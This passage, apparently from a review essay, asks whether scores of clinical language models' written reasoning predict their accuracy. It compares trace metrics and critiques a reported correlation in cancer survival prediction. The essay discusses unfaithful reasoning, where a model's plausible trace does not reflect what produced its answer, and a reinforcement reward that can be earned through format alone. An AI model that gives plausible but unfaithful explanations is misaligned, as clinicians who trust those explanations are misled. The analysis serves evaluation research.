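# Can scores of written reasoning predict the accuracy of clinical language models?

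## What is being compared, and what a correlation could show

A clinical language model is any language model used for medical questions, patient records or clinical predictions, whether or not it was trained specially for medicine. Many of these models write out several steps of reasoning before they answer. Researchers have begun to grade this text, called a reasoning trace, rationale or chain of thought, for coherence, clinical quality, or resemblance to what an expert or another model wrote about the same patient. The resulting number is a trace score. Some researchers find that models with higher trace scores also give more accurate answers, and they infer that learning to reason in writing makes a model more reliable, but whether that inference holds depends on what they compared.

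In *OncoReason*, Hemadri, Guruju and colleagues (2025) gave several models the record of a 60-year-old woman with lung adenocarcinoma who was a current or former smoker. The record gives the cancer's stage as 1–3 but lists tumours in the lung, adrenal glands, bone, brain, abdomen and lymph nodes. She had received five chemotherapy drugs, eleven weeks of the immunotherapy drug nivolumab, and radiation. One of the models, a version of the medical model Med42 that they had trained further, wrote a reasoning trace of seven steps. It began with her age and smoking, described the spread of the tumours, noted that this spread conflicts with the recorded stage, treated the succession of chemotherapy drugs as a sign of resistance, and concluded that her prognosis was poor. It then predicted that she was deceased, with a survival of 33 months.

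Most of this would seem sensible to a clinician. But step five counts the absence of radiation therapy against the patient, even though her record lists radiation therapy. Two other models made the same mistake in their traces for her. A reader of this trace cannot tell whether the mistake pushed the model's prediction towards death, or whether the model would have given the same answer without step five, or without any steps at all.

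### The answer, the trace and the measures of accuracy

One way to start finding out is to ask the model for its answer alone, with no written reasoning. This is direct answering. Wu, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *Why Chain of Thought Fails in Clinical Text Understanding*, put the two ways of asking into notation. A model $M$ receives an instruction $p$ and a clinical text $x$. Under direct answering it returns only an answer:

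$$\hat{y} = M(p_{\text{direct}}, x)$$

Under a reasoning prompt it returns a trace $r$ and then an answer $a$:

$$(r, a) = M(p_{\text{reason}}, x)$$

Wu and colleagues compute accuracy by checking only $a$ against the correct answer. Accuracy and the trace score therefore measure different parts of the same output, and whether they are correlated is an open empirical question.

The meaning of "accurate" varies with the task. Exam questions, such as those in MedQA and MedMCQA, have one right option, and researchers report accuracy as the share of questions the model answers correctly. The same measure works for diagnosis when the model picks from a fixed list. In *Critique of impure reason*, Sim and Chen (2025) call all such measures conclusion-based because they ignore the reasoning behind the answer, and contrast them with rationale-based evaluation, in which experts or programs grade that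 reasoning.

Plain accuracy works badly when one outcome is rare. Suppose that 10 patients in 100 died. A model that predicts "living" for everybody is 90% accurate and has found none of the deaths. A more useful model predicts death for 12 patients and is right about 6 of them. It too is 90% accurate, because it makes six false alarms and misses four deaths. The F1 score separates the two. It combines precision, the share of predicted deaths that were real (6 of 12, or 0.5), with recall, the share of real deaths that the model found (6 of 10, or 0.6):

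$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times \text{precision} \times \text{recall}}{\text{precision} + \text{recall}} = \frac{2 \times 0.5 \times 0.6}{0.5 + 0.6} \approx 0.55$$

The model that never predicts death has an F1 of 0 for death. Researchers who care equally about both outcomes compute F1 for each and average the two to get macro-F1.

F1 is also the usual measure for extraction, where the model must pull drugs, findings or events out of a patient's notes. It suits this task because it doesn't require a count of everything the model correctly left out, and there is no sensible way to make that count. Wu and colleagues use a strict form of F1, which requires the model to recover an event together with all its attributes. Survival prediction often needs both F1, for whether the patient died, and mean absolute error, for how long the patient lived. Mean absolute error is the average number of months by which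 the predictions are off. For summaries and free-text answers, Wu and colleagues use ROUGE, which measures word overlap with a reference text. If "accuracy" is measured by textual similarity, its correlation with another measure of textual similarity is not very surprising.

High accuracy on one task can also be weak evidence of high accuracy on another. Jiang, Ibrahim and Teo (2026), in *A Rubric Landscape for Evaluating Clinical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, cite work by Alaa and colleagues in which a leading model's success on exam items only weakly predicted its success on real clinical cases, and the ranking of models could reverse between the two. A trace score that correlates with exam accuracy might therefore not correlate with accuracy on real cases.

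### Four claims that papers run together

Hemadri and colleagues report that trace scores correlate strongly with accuracy, and take this as support for the view that structured reasoning promotes generalisation. Getting from the correlation to that view requires at least four claims, each of which needs its own evidence.

1. *Association*: trace scores and accuracy rise together. To show this, researchers need both measurements for the same set of models or the same set of cases, and enough of them that chance is an unlikely explanation.
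2. *Prediction*: the trace score separates right answers from wrong ones on cases that nobody used in choosing or tuning the score. The score also has to work without the correct answer, because a clinician with a new patient does not have it. A common summary is the AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen correct answer gets a higher score than a randomly chosen wrong one. Chance gives 0.5.
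3. *Causation*: the trace helps to produce the answer. This takes an intervention. Researchers must remove, replace or alter the trace, keep everything else fixed, and see whether the answer changes.
4. *Generalisation*: learning to write such traces makes a model more accurate on new kinds of patients. The natural experiment trains one model twice on the same patients, once with traces and once with answers only, and then compares the two versions on patients from another hospital, period or population.

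*Coverage-Aware Reasoning with Medical Tokens for Diagnosis Prediction* (2026) proposes a controlled test of whether a reasoning trace causes a model to rank possible diagnoses more accurately. The test holds the trained model, the patient's history $H$ and the answer format fixed, and compares the probability of each diagnosis $y$ with the trace $\tau$, $p(y \mid H, \tau)$, to its probability without the trace, $p(y \mid H)$. If the trace contributes, correct diagnoses should rank higher when it is present. The paper also calls for equal computation and equal numbers of sampled answers, because a gain could otherwise come from giving the model more attempts.

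One of these claims can be true while another is false. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) describes a hypothetical system that explains its answers by highlighting words in the input. It highlights random content words when its answer is right and random punctuation marks when its answer is wrong. Users would soon learn to distrust answers with highlighted punctuation and would make better decisions as a result, even though the highlighted text had nothing to do with how the system reached its answers. A trace score could likewise reach an excellent AUROC even if the reasoning it scores played no part in producing the answers.

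The quality of a model's written reasoning does not always match the accuracy of its answer. *When Chain-of-Thought Backfires* (2026) describes a multiple-choice question about the treatment of acute gout. When prompted to answer directly, the model correctly chose colchicine. When prompted to reason, it wrote that allopurinol is for long-term prevention and that colchicine works in acute flares, then weighed side effects and chose allopurinol. Most of this reasoning reads like a competent pharmacology note, yet the request for it seems to have made the answer worse. We cannot tell from one question whether the content of the reasoning caused the change or merely the different prompt. In *Do I Trust the AI?* (2026), a study of how people judge AI-assisted diagnosis, Gemini 2.5 Pro identified a rare neurological condition that most of the human participants had missed, but its reasoning was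 incoherent and did not support the diagnosis with evidence. Reasoning quality and accuracy could still be correlated across many cases, so the strength of the relation needs to be measured.

### Plausible and faithful

A trace is plausible if it convinces a human reader, and faithful if it correctly reports what produced the model's answer. The distinction is easiest to see with a deliberately silly model. Suppose that a survival model has picked up one shortcut from its training data, and predicts death whenever a record runs to more than two pages. It could explain the same prediction in either of these ways:

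- Plausible but not faithful: "The cancer has reached the brain and bone despite several lines of chemotherapy, so the outlook is poor."
- Faithful but not plausible: "The record is more than two pages long, so the patient has died."

An oncologist would give the first line a good mark and the second almost none, and so would a program that measures similarity to an oncologist's reasoning. Jacovi and Goldberg therefore argue that tests of faithfulness should not rely on human judgement of an explanation's quality, because people who could already see how the model worked would not need the explanation. They also recommend measuring degrees of faithfulness rather than treating it as all or nothing, since any readable explanation leaves something out.

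Agarwal, Tanneru and Lakkaraju (2024), in *Faithfulness vs. Plausibility*, apply the distinction to language models and argue that the demand for friendly, convincing explanations may lead developers to favour plausibility over faithfulness. They give clinical decision support as one example of where this could do harm, because a doctor may accept an unfaithful explanation without checking it. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability*, give a more demanding definition. Each step must matter to the answer, the conclusion must depend on the stated reasoning, and the trace must include every critical cause. They add soundness, meaning correct reasoning by the standards of the field, but note that if a model reasons badly, a faithful trace will show bad reasoning.

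*From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) gives a general reason to doubt that the trace in the lung cancer case meets these conditions: a model generates its explanation by the same process as its prediction, and has no separate access to how it reached that prediction. The paper also acknowledges that asking for an explanation may change the prediction, so a trace can influence an answer without accurately describing what caused it. Researchers therefore test faithfulness by changing something, such as a word in the question, and observing the effect. In one example from *Right Diagnoses, Decorative Reasoning* (Xu, Gao and colleagues, 2026), the researchers changed "acute" to "chronic" in a question about mountain sickness, but the model still wrote about the acute form and gave the same answer.

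Barez and colleagues examined 1,000 recent papers on reasoning traces and found that 14 of the 35 medical ones (40%) based their methods or safety arguments on the assumption that the trace was a true account of the model's computation. Jiang and colleagues avoid this assumption in their review of clinical scoring schemes. They treat the target of scoring as *expressed* reasoning, and note that a response can be complete and correct even if the stated reasoning did not cause it.

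### Correlation and confounding

A correlation coefficient condenses a set of paired measurements into one number between −1 and 1. For trace scores $x_i$ and accuracies $y_i$, with averages $\bar{x}$ and $\bar{y}$, Pearson's coefficient is

$$r = \frac{\sum_i (x_i - \bar{x})(y_i - \bar{y})}{\sqrt{\sum_i (x_i - \bar{x})^2 \sum_i (y_i - \bar{y})^2}}$$

Pearson's coefficient is positive when above-average trace scores tend to go with above-average accuracy, and reaches 1 only when all the points lie on a rising straight line. Spearman's coefficient applies the same formula to ranks, which makes it less sensitive to outliers. Neither measures how much accuracy changes as trace scores rise. A coefficient of 0.9 is compatible with accuracy rising from 60% to 61% over the whole range of trace scores, or from 40% to 90%. The interpretation also depends on whether $i$ counts models, each with an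 average trace score and an overall accuracy, or patients, each with one trace and an answer that is right or wrong.

Two quantities can correlate strongly without affecting each other if a third factor, called a confounder, affects both. Across models, the obvious candidate is general ability, because a larger model trained on more medical text will probably write better clinical prose and also get more answers right, including under direct answering. Across cases, it is difficulty. Wu and colleagues sorted cases by trace length and found that accuracy fell as traces grew longer. The same models also did somewhat worse on the cases with longer traces under direct answering, which produces no trace, so part of the decline must come from the cases themselves. But the accuracy gap between the two ways of asking also widened with trace length, which difficulty alone does not readily explain.

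### What a clinician needs to know

Physicians already face these questions at work. In the American Medical Association's *2026 Physician Survey on Augmented Intelligence*, conducted in January and February, more than 80% of 1,692 respondents said they use AI professionally, double the share in 2023. Nearly 40% use it to summarize research and standards of care. In November, *Despite concerns, AI becomes daily fixture in physician workflows* (Vaidya, 2026) reported on a new survey in which many physicians used AI to make clinical decisions despite concerns about its accuracy.

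A clinician deciding whether to trust a model's answer has one patient, one answer and one trace. A correlation between trace quality and accuracy across a group of models helps her little, because she needs to predict whether this particular answer is correct. Even an unfaithful trace would help her do that if its quality reliably tracked correctness. Using the trace to correct the model requires more. If she notices that the lung cancer trace overlooks the radiation therapy, she can expect fixing step five to improve the prediction only if that step influenced it.

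Explanations do not reliably protect clinicians from bad advice. *AI Consilium* (2026) describes a randomised study by Jabbour and colleagues in which systematically biased AI recommendations lowered clinicians' diagnostic accuracy, and visual explanations did not eliminate the effect. Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, studied cited sources, which are not reasoning traces but raise a similar problem. They had 46 physicians answer dermatology questions alone, then see a model's answer and citations, judge whether the citations supported the answer, and answer again. The physicians' accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. Perceived support also tracked the model's accuracy, which was 92.9% on questions where most raters thought the citations supported its answer and 65.8% on the rest.

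When the model was wrong and the physician had started out right, physicians who saw no supporting citation kept their correct answer in 23 of 25 decisions, while those who thought a citation supported the model kept theirs in only 8 of 23. These numbers are small, and Chanda and colleagues did not randomly assign whether physicians saw support, so confounding is possible here too. Physicians who already doubted their own answer may have been more likely to see support for the model's.

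## Choosing a score for the reasoning text

To test whether better reasoning goes with better answers, researchers first have to give each reasoning trace a numerical score. The choice of score matters because two common scores can rank the same pair of traces in opposite orders. *A roadmap for medical large language models*, a review of the field, notes that much of the medical literature still relies on exam-style questions or on metrics that compare a model's text with a reference text. Several of those metrics come from research on translation and summarisation, and an example with an invented patient shows how they score clinical reasoning.

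The patient is a 71-year-old man with lung cancer, and the task is to predict whether he will be alive in a year. His record reads: "The latest scan shows tumours in the liver. The cancer grew during both courses of chemotherapy. The patient now spends most of the day in bed." He died five months later. An oncologist wrote the reference trace, and two models wrote the others.

| Step | Reference trace | Copied trace (wrong) | Reworded trace (right) |
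|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The cancer has spread to the liver. | The cancer has spread to the liver. | Scans show metastases in the liver. |
| 2 | It grew during both courses of chemotherapy. | It shrank during both courses of chemotherapy. | Two drug regimens failed to stop the tumour. |
| 3 | He is too weak to have more treatment. | He is strong enough to have more treatment. | His frailty rules out further therapy. |
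| 4 | He is unlikely to survive another year. | He is likely to survive another year. | Death within twelve months is probable. |

The copied trace differs from the oncologist's in four words but ends in the opposite prediction. The reworded trace matches the oncologist's reasoning at every step but shares almost none of the wording.

### Word overlap

BLEU is a score that Papineni, Roukos and colleagues, in *BLEU*, proposed in 2002 for judging machine translation. It needs only the text and one or more references. It works with n-grams, which are runs of $n$ consecutive words, and measures what share of the n-grams $g$ in the trace also occur in the reference:

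$$p_n = \frac{\sum_{g} \min\big(\text{count}_{\text{trace}}(g),\ \text{count}_{\text{ref}}(g)\big)}{\sum_{g} \text{count}_{\text{trace}}(g)}$$

The minimum prevents a text from earning credit for repeating a word more often than the reference does. Papineni and colleagues give the example of a "translation" that is just the word "the" seven times. Their reference contains "the" twice, so the precision is 2/7 instead of 7/7.

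The copied trace has 29 words, of which 25 match the reference, so $p_1 = 25/29 \approx 0.86$. It has 25 word pairs, excluding any that cross a full stop, and 18 of them match, so $p_2 = 18/25 = 0.72$. The reworded trace has 26 words and 22 pairs. Five words match ("the" twice, "liver", "to" and "is") and one pair matches ("the liver"), so $p_1 = 5/26 \approx 0.19$ and $p_2 = 1/22 \approx 0.05$.

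Precision alone would favour very short texts, since a trace consisting only of the words "the liver" would get a perfect mark. BLEU therefore combines the precisions in a geometric average and multiplies the result by a brevity penalty, BP. For a trace of $c$ words and a reference of $r$ words,

$$\text{BLEU} = \text{BP} \cdot \exp\left(\sum_{n=1}^{N} w_n \log p_n\right), \qquad \text{BP} = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } c > r \\ e^{\,1 - r/c} & \text{if } c \le r \end{cases}$$

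where the weights $w_n$ sum to one. With $N = 2$ and equal weights, BLEU is 0.79 for the copied trace and 0.08 for the reworded one. With the usual $N = 4$ the reworded trace gets exactly zero, because it shares no run of three words with the reference and one zero wipes out a geometric average.

Papineni and colleagues knew about this harshness but expected it to be very rare in a large test corpus. They also warned that BLEU only needs to match human judgement on average over a corpus, and that scores for single sentences will often differ from it, which seriously limits its use for scoring one patient's trace. The same human translator scored 0.35 against four reference translations and 0.26 against two, so BLEU scores from datasets with different numbers of references are not comparable.

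ROUGE-L, which Lin, in *ROUGE*, designed for scoring summaries, does not require matching words to be adjacent. A program finds the longest sequence of words that occurs in the same order in both texts, with gaps allowed. If that sequence has $L$ words, the reference $m$ and the trace $n$, then

$$\text{recall} = \frac{L}{m}, \qquad \text{precision} = \frac{L}{n}$$

and ROUGE-L is their F1 when the two count equally. For the copied trace $L$ is 25 and the score is 0.86. For the reworded trace $L$ is 4 and the score is 0.15.

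Lin's example shows how far word order helps. Against the reference "police killed the gunman", the sentences "police kill the gunman" and "the gunman kill police" each share one word pair, so counting pairs gives them the same score. ROUGE-L correctly ranks the first higher, scoring them 0.75 and 0.5, but 0.5 is still high for a sentence that reverses who kills whom. In the copied trace, single words change the meaning while the word order stays intact, so ROUGE-L's sensitivity to order does not help.

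### Embeddings and medical concepts

BLEU also punishes paraphrase. Zhang, Kishore and colleagues (2019), in *BERTScore*, give the reference "people like foreign cars", for which BLEU prefers "people like visiting places abroad" to "consumers prefer imported cars". Their remedy is to compare embeddings, the lists of numbers with which a language model represents each word in its context. Words used in similar ways tend to get similar lists, and the cosine of the angle between two lists measures how similar they are. Each word in one text is paired with its closest counterpart in the other. If $\mathbf{x}_i$ are the $k$ embeddings from the reference and $\hat{\mathbf{x}}_j$ the $l$ embeddings from the trace, all scaled to length one, then

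$$R_{\text{BERT}} = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i} \max_{j}\ \mathbf{x}_i^{\top}\hat{\mathbf{x}}_j, \qquad P_{\text{BERT}} = \frac{1}{l}\sum_{j} \max_{i}\ \mathbf{x}_i^{\top}\hat{\mathbf{x}}_j$$

and BERTScore is usually the F1 of the two. "Therapy" in the reworded trace can now earn credit for its closeness to "treatment".

But the score is still an average over words, and a single word can reverse a conclusion. Suppose a trace repeats the oncologist's 29 words but replaces "unlikely" with "likely". If "unlikely" has no match and every other word has a perfect one, recall is still 28/29, or 0.97. In practice, the change would also slightly shift the embeddings of nearby words, and "likely" would probably count as a fairly close match for "unlikely".

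Zhang and colleagues offer an optional weighting that gives rare words more influence, with weight $-\log(\text{share of references containing the word})$. This could make matters worse for survival prediction, because a common word such as "unlikely" would get less weight even when it is central to the prediction. If half of all reference traces contain "unlikely", its weight is about 0.7, while a word found in one trace in twenty gets about 3.0.

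Raw BERTScores also tend to fall in a narrow range. Zhang and colleagues suggest rescaling them to $(R_{\text{BERT}} - b)/(1 - b)$, where the baseline $b$ is the average score of a million random sentence pairs. This makes scores easier to read without changing the ranking. Their evidence that BERTScore correlates with human judgement comes from translation and image captions, where a single wrong word seldom matters as much as it does in a prognosis.

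Medical-concept overlap compares the traces at the level of diseases, findings and treatments. A program maps each phrase to a code in a medical vocabulary, so that "hepatic metastases" and "tumours in the liver" can receive the same code, and then compares the sets of codes $C$:

$$\text{concept recall} = \frac{|C_{\text{trace}} \cap C_{\text{ref}}|}{|C_{\text{ref}}|}$$

Software for the first step exists. Qiu, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Quantifying the Reasoning Abilities of LLMs on Real-world Clinical Cases*, use it to flag reports of rare diseases, but not to score traces. For the invented patient, a program that looks for diseases and treatments might find liver metastasis and chemotherapy in the reference. The copied trace mentions both, so its recall is 1. The reworded trace also gets 1 if the program recognises "drug regimens" as chemotherapy, and 0.5 if it does not. Concept overlap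 can give credit for synonyms, but a list of concepts does not record whether the tumour grew or shrank.

### Relevance to the case and coherence between steps

A researcher without a reference trace can compare the model's trace with the patient's record, or compare its steps with each other. Golovneva, Chen and colleagues (2022), in *ROSCOE*, offer scores of both kinds. To measure step-to-case relevance, they compute an embedding for each step $h_i$ and each sentence $s_j$ of the source text, take the closest sentence for each step, and average over the $N$ steps:

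$$\text{relevance} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \frac{1 + \max_j \cos(h_i, s_j)}{2}$$

The "Faithfulness-Step" score measures grounding in the source text, not faithfulness to what produced the answer. A step with a cosine similarity of zero with every sentence in the record still gets 0.5, and a step copied from the record gets 1. A model could therefore get a perfect score by repeating the record without any reasoning. "It shrank during both courses of chemotherapy" would probably score well too, because the record contains an almost identical sentence.

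Coherence is harder to pin down. One simple score averages the similarity of neighbouring steps:

$$\text{coherence} = \frac{1}{N-1}\sum_{i=1}^{N-1} \cos(h_i, h_{i+1})$$

A score that rewards similarity between steps gives a perfect 1 to a trace that repeats one sentence four times. Golovneva and colleagues treat such similarity as a fault, and their repetition score, $\big(1 - \max_{j<i}\cos(h_i, h_j)\big)/2$, gives the same trace 0. Two researchers could therefore measure similarity between steps and draw opposite conclusions about the trace's quality.

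Looking for contradictions makes more sense. Golovneva and colleagues use a classifier, a model trained to recognise when one sentence contradicts another, to estimate the probability $p_{\text{contr}}$ for every pair of steps. Their self-consistency score is one minus the highest of these probabilities:

$$\text{self-consistency} = 1 - \max_{j<i}\ p_{\text{contr}}(h_i, h_j)$$

The copied trace should do very well here because it is coherent, although it describes the wrong patient. A man whose cancer had shrunk and who was strong enough for more treatment might well survive the year. A companion score uses the same formula to compare each step with each sentence of the source. It should catch "shrank" if the classifier can handle medical language, but Golovneva and colleagues did not develop it for that purpose. Even on mathematical and logical questions, Li, Ganti and colleagues (2025),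 in *Rethinking Human Preference Evaluation of LLM Rationales*, found that the ROSCOE scores could be noisy and were very sensitive to a trace's style.

### Step coverage and judge models

Step coverage starts from the reasoning a good answer requires:

$$\text{step coverage} = \frac{\text{required steps present in the trace}}{\text{required steps}}$$

If the oncologist's four steps are the required ones, the copied trace scores 1/4 for coverage because it includes only the first, and the reworded trace scores 4/4. Word-pair precision ranked them the other way round, at 0.72 for the copied trace and 0.05 for the reworded one. This patient would therefore count as evidence that better reasoning goes with worse predictions in a study that used precision, but with better predictions in one that used coverage.

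In *Automating expert-level medical reasoning evaluation of large language models*, Zhou, Xie and colleagues (2025) compute step coverage in three ways on MedThink-Bench, a set of 500 difficult medical questions. Two physicians annotated each question with the reasoning steps needed to answer it, and a third settled disagreements.

- *Experts.* Medical professionals decide how many steps the question requires and count how many of them appear in the trace.
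- *A judge model with a reference.* The judge receives the question, the whole trace and one annotated step at a time, and answers yes or no to whether the trace supports that step. The score is the share of yeses.
- *A judge model without a reference.* The judge estimates for itself how many steps the question requires and how many of them the trace supports. It still sees the correct answer.

Speed and low cost are strong arguments for judges. The experts took about 62 hours to assess the traces, while GPT-4o-mini with the reference steps took 52 minutes and cost 80 cents. Its scores were also much closer to the experts' with the reference steps than without them. The twelve models' average scores ranged from 0.82 to 0.91 without the reference steps and from 0.48 to 0.77 with them. Scores may be higher without the reference because a judge that writes its own list of required steps while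 looking at the trace tends to list steps the trace already contains.

Scores can depend more on the judge than on the model being judged. Zhou and colleagues had ten judges score the same Llama-3.3-70B traces using reference steps. The larger judges gave average scores between 0.52 and 0.55, while three small ones gave averages between 0.70 and 0.89. In one error they examined, the judge gave credit for a line of reasoning that was later rejected in the trace. *Medical Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2026) also describes judge-based clinical benchmarks as sensitive to the choice of judge. Its own benchmark tests decisions against plausible wrong options, which makes scoring reproducible but does not score the trace.

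Many researchers ask a judge for a loose score, such as a mark out of ten for overall quality. Li and colleagues divided quality into twelve attributes and looked for those that best predicted which of two responses people preferred. Correctness, plausibility and completeness were among the best predictors, so an overall mark may partly measure how believable a trace sounds. The three judge models in that study also often differed on which attributes mattered most.

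Jiang and colleagues cite work by Lee and colleagues in which breaking an evaluation into yes-or-no questions raised the average agreement between judges by 0.45, but caution that this is raw agreement, which can be high by chance. Two judges who each say yes to 90% of steps at random will agree 82% of the time. Jiang and colleagues also cite an audit of 21 judge models by Norman and colleagues, in which raw agreement exceeded chance-corrected agreement by 33 to 41 percentage points.

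Step coverage has two gaps that would remain even with a perfect judge. The first is that it doesn't penalize false additions. If the copied trace is added to the end of the reworded one, the result still contains all four required steps. A strict judge might object to the contradictions, but the formula doesn't require it to. Jiang and colleagues report a similar problem in long expert-level texts from nine fields, including medicine, where Ruan and colleagues found that checklist coverage was only weakly correlated with accuracy.

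Plain coverage also treats every step as equally important. A trace that gets the first three steps right and then wrongly predicts survival scores 3/4. If the conclusion were weighted 5 and each other step 1, the trace would score 3/8, which seems fairer. Jiang and colleagues describe a study by Ismail and colleagues in which physicians weighted the items on such checklists. The models met 80% to 90% of the simple, low-stakes criteria but only 32% to 42% of those critical to safety.

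### Efficiency, factuality and completeness

Qiu and colleagues built MedR-Bench, which gives three separate scores for the quality of a reasoning trace. The benchmark contains 1,453 published case reports, 957 about diagnosis and 496 about treatment, with reference reasoning that GPT-4o extracted from their discussion sections. *Medmarks* (2026), a suite of medical benchmarks, includes MedR-Bench. A system built on GPT-4o sorts each step of a model's trace as restatement of the record, repetition of an earlier conclusion, irrelevant material or actual reasoning, and counts only actual reasoning as effective. For each effective step, the system searches the web, summarises the top three pages and decides whether the step agrees with them. Finally, it looks for each reference step in the trace.

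$$\text{efficiency} = \frac{\text{effective steps}}{\text{all steps}} \qquad \text{factuality} = \frac{\text{correct effective steps}}{\text{effective steps}} \qquad \text{completeness} = \frac{\text{reference steps found}}{\text{reference steps}}$$

Completeness is step coverage, measured using a judge and a reference. Efficiency gives no credit for steps that restate the patient's record. For the invented patient, the oncologist's reference trace would score only 2/4 because steps 1 and 2 restate his record, although a clinician would surely want to see that evidence cited.

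Factuality has a more worrying gap, because the web pages contain general medical knowledge but nothing about the individual patient. In the *OncoReason* trace, the general claim behind the mistaken step about radiation therapy might well pass a web search. Catching the mistake would require checking the step against the patient's record.

Qiu and colleagues tested five models released between November 2024 and January 2025, and the three scores ranked them differently. When diagnosing from full test results, Qwen-QwQ had the lowest efficiency, 71%, because it wrote so much, but it covered 80% of the reference steps, more than any other open model. High factuality also did not guarantee good decisions. In treatment planning, most models had factuality above 95%, but the system accepted only about 31% of the best model's plans as correct. For rare diseases, the share of DeepSeek-R1's plans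 accepted as correct fell from 30.5% to 27.3%, while the reasoning scores hardly changed.

Human evaluators checked samples of 100 cases and agreed with the system on 98% of its efficiency judgements, 99% for factuality and 90% for completeness. The factuality figure is less reassuring than it looks, because if more than nine steps in ten are factual, a program that approved every step would also agree with the evaluators more than 90% of the time.

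Researchers must also decide which text to score. DeepSeek-R1 produces a passage of thinking and then a formal answer with its own explanation, and Qiu and colleagues scored the two separately. A paper that reports one trace score for such a model should state which passage it used.

### What clinical rubrics cover

In their October 2026 review, Jiang and colleagues sort the available rubrics and benchmarks by six dimensions of clinical reasoning and find none that covers all six. The best-covered dimensions are problem representation (how well a text condenses the case into its important features) and reasoning about possible diagnoses and treatments. R-IDEA, a rubric that medical educators designed for doctors' admission notes, scores the summary, the possible diagnoses, the explanation and the alternatives. Different raters using R-IDEA gave fairly consistent scores (an intraclass correlation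 of 0.84, where 1 is perfect), but nobody has yet established the same consistency for text written by language models. HealthBench uses physician-written criteria, with negative weights for harmful content, and mainly measures the quality of the answer.

TIMER-Eval, the one dedicated test of reasoning over time, checks whether a model keeps events in order and identifies trends across a patient's records. It does not check whether the model notices that a later entry overrides an earlier one. That would matter for the woman with lung cancer, whose recorded stage conflicts with the spread of her tumours.

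Researchers are only beginning to test models on uncertainty and counterfactual reasoning (whether a changed detail changes the diagnosis). Jiang and colleagues cite a test by Du and colleagues in which models preserved the original level of diagnostic uncertainty in fewer than half of cases. Changing "unlikely to survive another year" to "will die this year" would be the same kind of error, and a lenient judge of step coverage might miss it.

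Jiang and colleagues find that faithfulness is the most poorly covered dimension. Only one clinical study removed reasoning steps to see whether the answer changed, and it used multiple-choice questions. No score computed from the text alone can fill this gap. They also warn against judging a benchmark by its name. DR.BENCH stands for "diagnostic reasoning benchmark", but it scores its tasks with metrics such as ROUGE-L and F1, and the copied trace shows that a high ROUGE-L can mean little.

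Only scores that need neither a reference trace nor the correct answer can be used for a new patient.

| Score | Needed besides the trace | Question it can answer |
|---|---|---|
| BLEU, ROUGE-L | Reference trace | How much of the wording matches the reference? |
| BERTScore | Reference trace | How closely do the individual words match the reference in meaning? |
| Concept overlap | Reference trace, medical vocabulary | Do both traces mention the same diseases, findings and treatments? |
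| Step-to-case relevance | Patient's record | Does each step resemble something in the record? |
| Consistency with the source | Patient's record | Does any step contradict the record? |
| Similarity of neighbouring steps | Nothing | Do consecutive steps stay on the same subject? |
| Self-consistency | Nothing | Do any two steps contradict each other? |
| Step coverage, experts | Question, correct answer, experts' time | What share of the necessary steps does the trace contain? |
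| Step coverage or completeness, judge with reference | Reference steps | What share of the reference steps can this judge find? |
| Step coverage, judge without reference | Question, correct answer | How complete does the trace look to this judge? |
| Efficiency | Patient's record, judge | What share of the steps add something new and relevant? |
| Factuality | Web search, judge | Do the effective steps agree with general medical knowledge? |

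## A reported strong correlation in cancer survival prediction

In October 2025 Hemadri and colleagues, who trained the model behind the lung cancer trace described earlier, reported that "interpretability metrics correlate strongly with accuracy". The metrics were BLEU, ROUGE and BERTScore, and their tables give a correlation coefficient of 0.98 between BLEU and F1 across seven models. But the correlation comes mostly from the gap between the models they trained and the models they did not, and the same BLEU scores correlate just as strongly with the F1 the models get when they write no reasoning.

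### The data and the training

The patients had lung, breast, colorectal, pancreatic or prostate cancer, and their records come from MSK-CHORD, a dataset from Memorial Sloan Kettering Cancer Center in New York. The dataset has clinical data and tumour sequencing for 24,950 patients, with some of the clinical details extracted from written records by software (MSK, 2024). Hemadri and colleagues used 80% of the patients for training and the other 20%, about 4,990, for testing. They turned each record into a short summary and asked models to predict whether the patient was alive and how many months they survived.

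The reference traces came from DeepSeek R1, a large reasoning model. Hemadri and colleagues gave it each patient's summary and survival outcome, which is one route to answer leakage, and it wrote roughly six steps of reasoning towards that outcome. They call these traces "expert-curated" at one point, but they describe no review by clinicians. They checked the traces with a program that measured how closely each step resembled the patient's summary (0.54 on average) and the neighbouring steps (0.46). *TwinWeaver* (2026), a study of models that forecast cancer patients' blood counts, also used traces from a model that had the true results. The forecasting model in that study gives its forecast before its reasoning, so the reasoning cannot have shaped the forecast.

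Hemadri and colleagues trained two base models, Llama 3 and Med42, each with eight billion parameters, in three ways:

- *Answers only.* The model learns to produce the survival status and the number of months from the summary.
- *Traces and answers.* The model also learns to reproduce the reference trace.
- *Traces and answers, then reinforcement learning.* The model writes several outputs for the same patient, a program scores them, and training makes the better-scored outputs more likely.

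For training with traces, they add a penalty $D$ for the distance between the model's trace $z$ and the reference trace $z^\star$, with a weight $\lambda$:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{SFT+CoT}} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{SFT}} + \lambda\, D(z, z^\star)$$

This term directly rewards resemblance to DeepSeek R1's writing, which is also what BLEU, ROUGE and BERTScore measure.

The reinforcement learning method is Group Relative Policy Optimization, or GRPO. An output earns 1 point if the survival status and the months both match the record exactly, 0.5 if the months are a whole number, 0.5 if the output follows a strict format, and 0.5 if it follows a looser version of that format. A model can therefore earn 1.5 of the 2.5 points through form alone, and none of the points depend on the quality of the reasoning. The program then compares each reward $r_i$ with the others in its group:

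$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}{\text{std}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}$$

Suppose the model writes four well-formatted outputs for one patient and only one has exactly the right answer. The rewards are 2.5, 1.5, 1.5 and 1.5, so the correct output gets an advantage of 1.73 and the others get −0.58. The advantage applies to the whole output, so a lucky guess also reinforces whatever reasoning came before it. If none of the four is exactly right, they all get the same reward and the model learns nothing from the comparison. This must happen often, because even the best model's predictions are off by 22 months on average. An output that correctly predicts death but misses the date by a month gets no more reward than one that is wrong about both.

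The GRPO objective keeps the penalty for departing from the reference trace, so training still pushes these models to imitate DeepSeek R1. Hemadri and colleagues list the "full MSK-CHORD" as training data for this stage. They probably mean the full training portion, but if they included the test patients, the GRPO results do not measure performance on unseen patients.

### The correlation, recomputed

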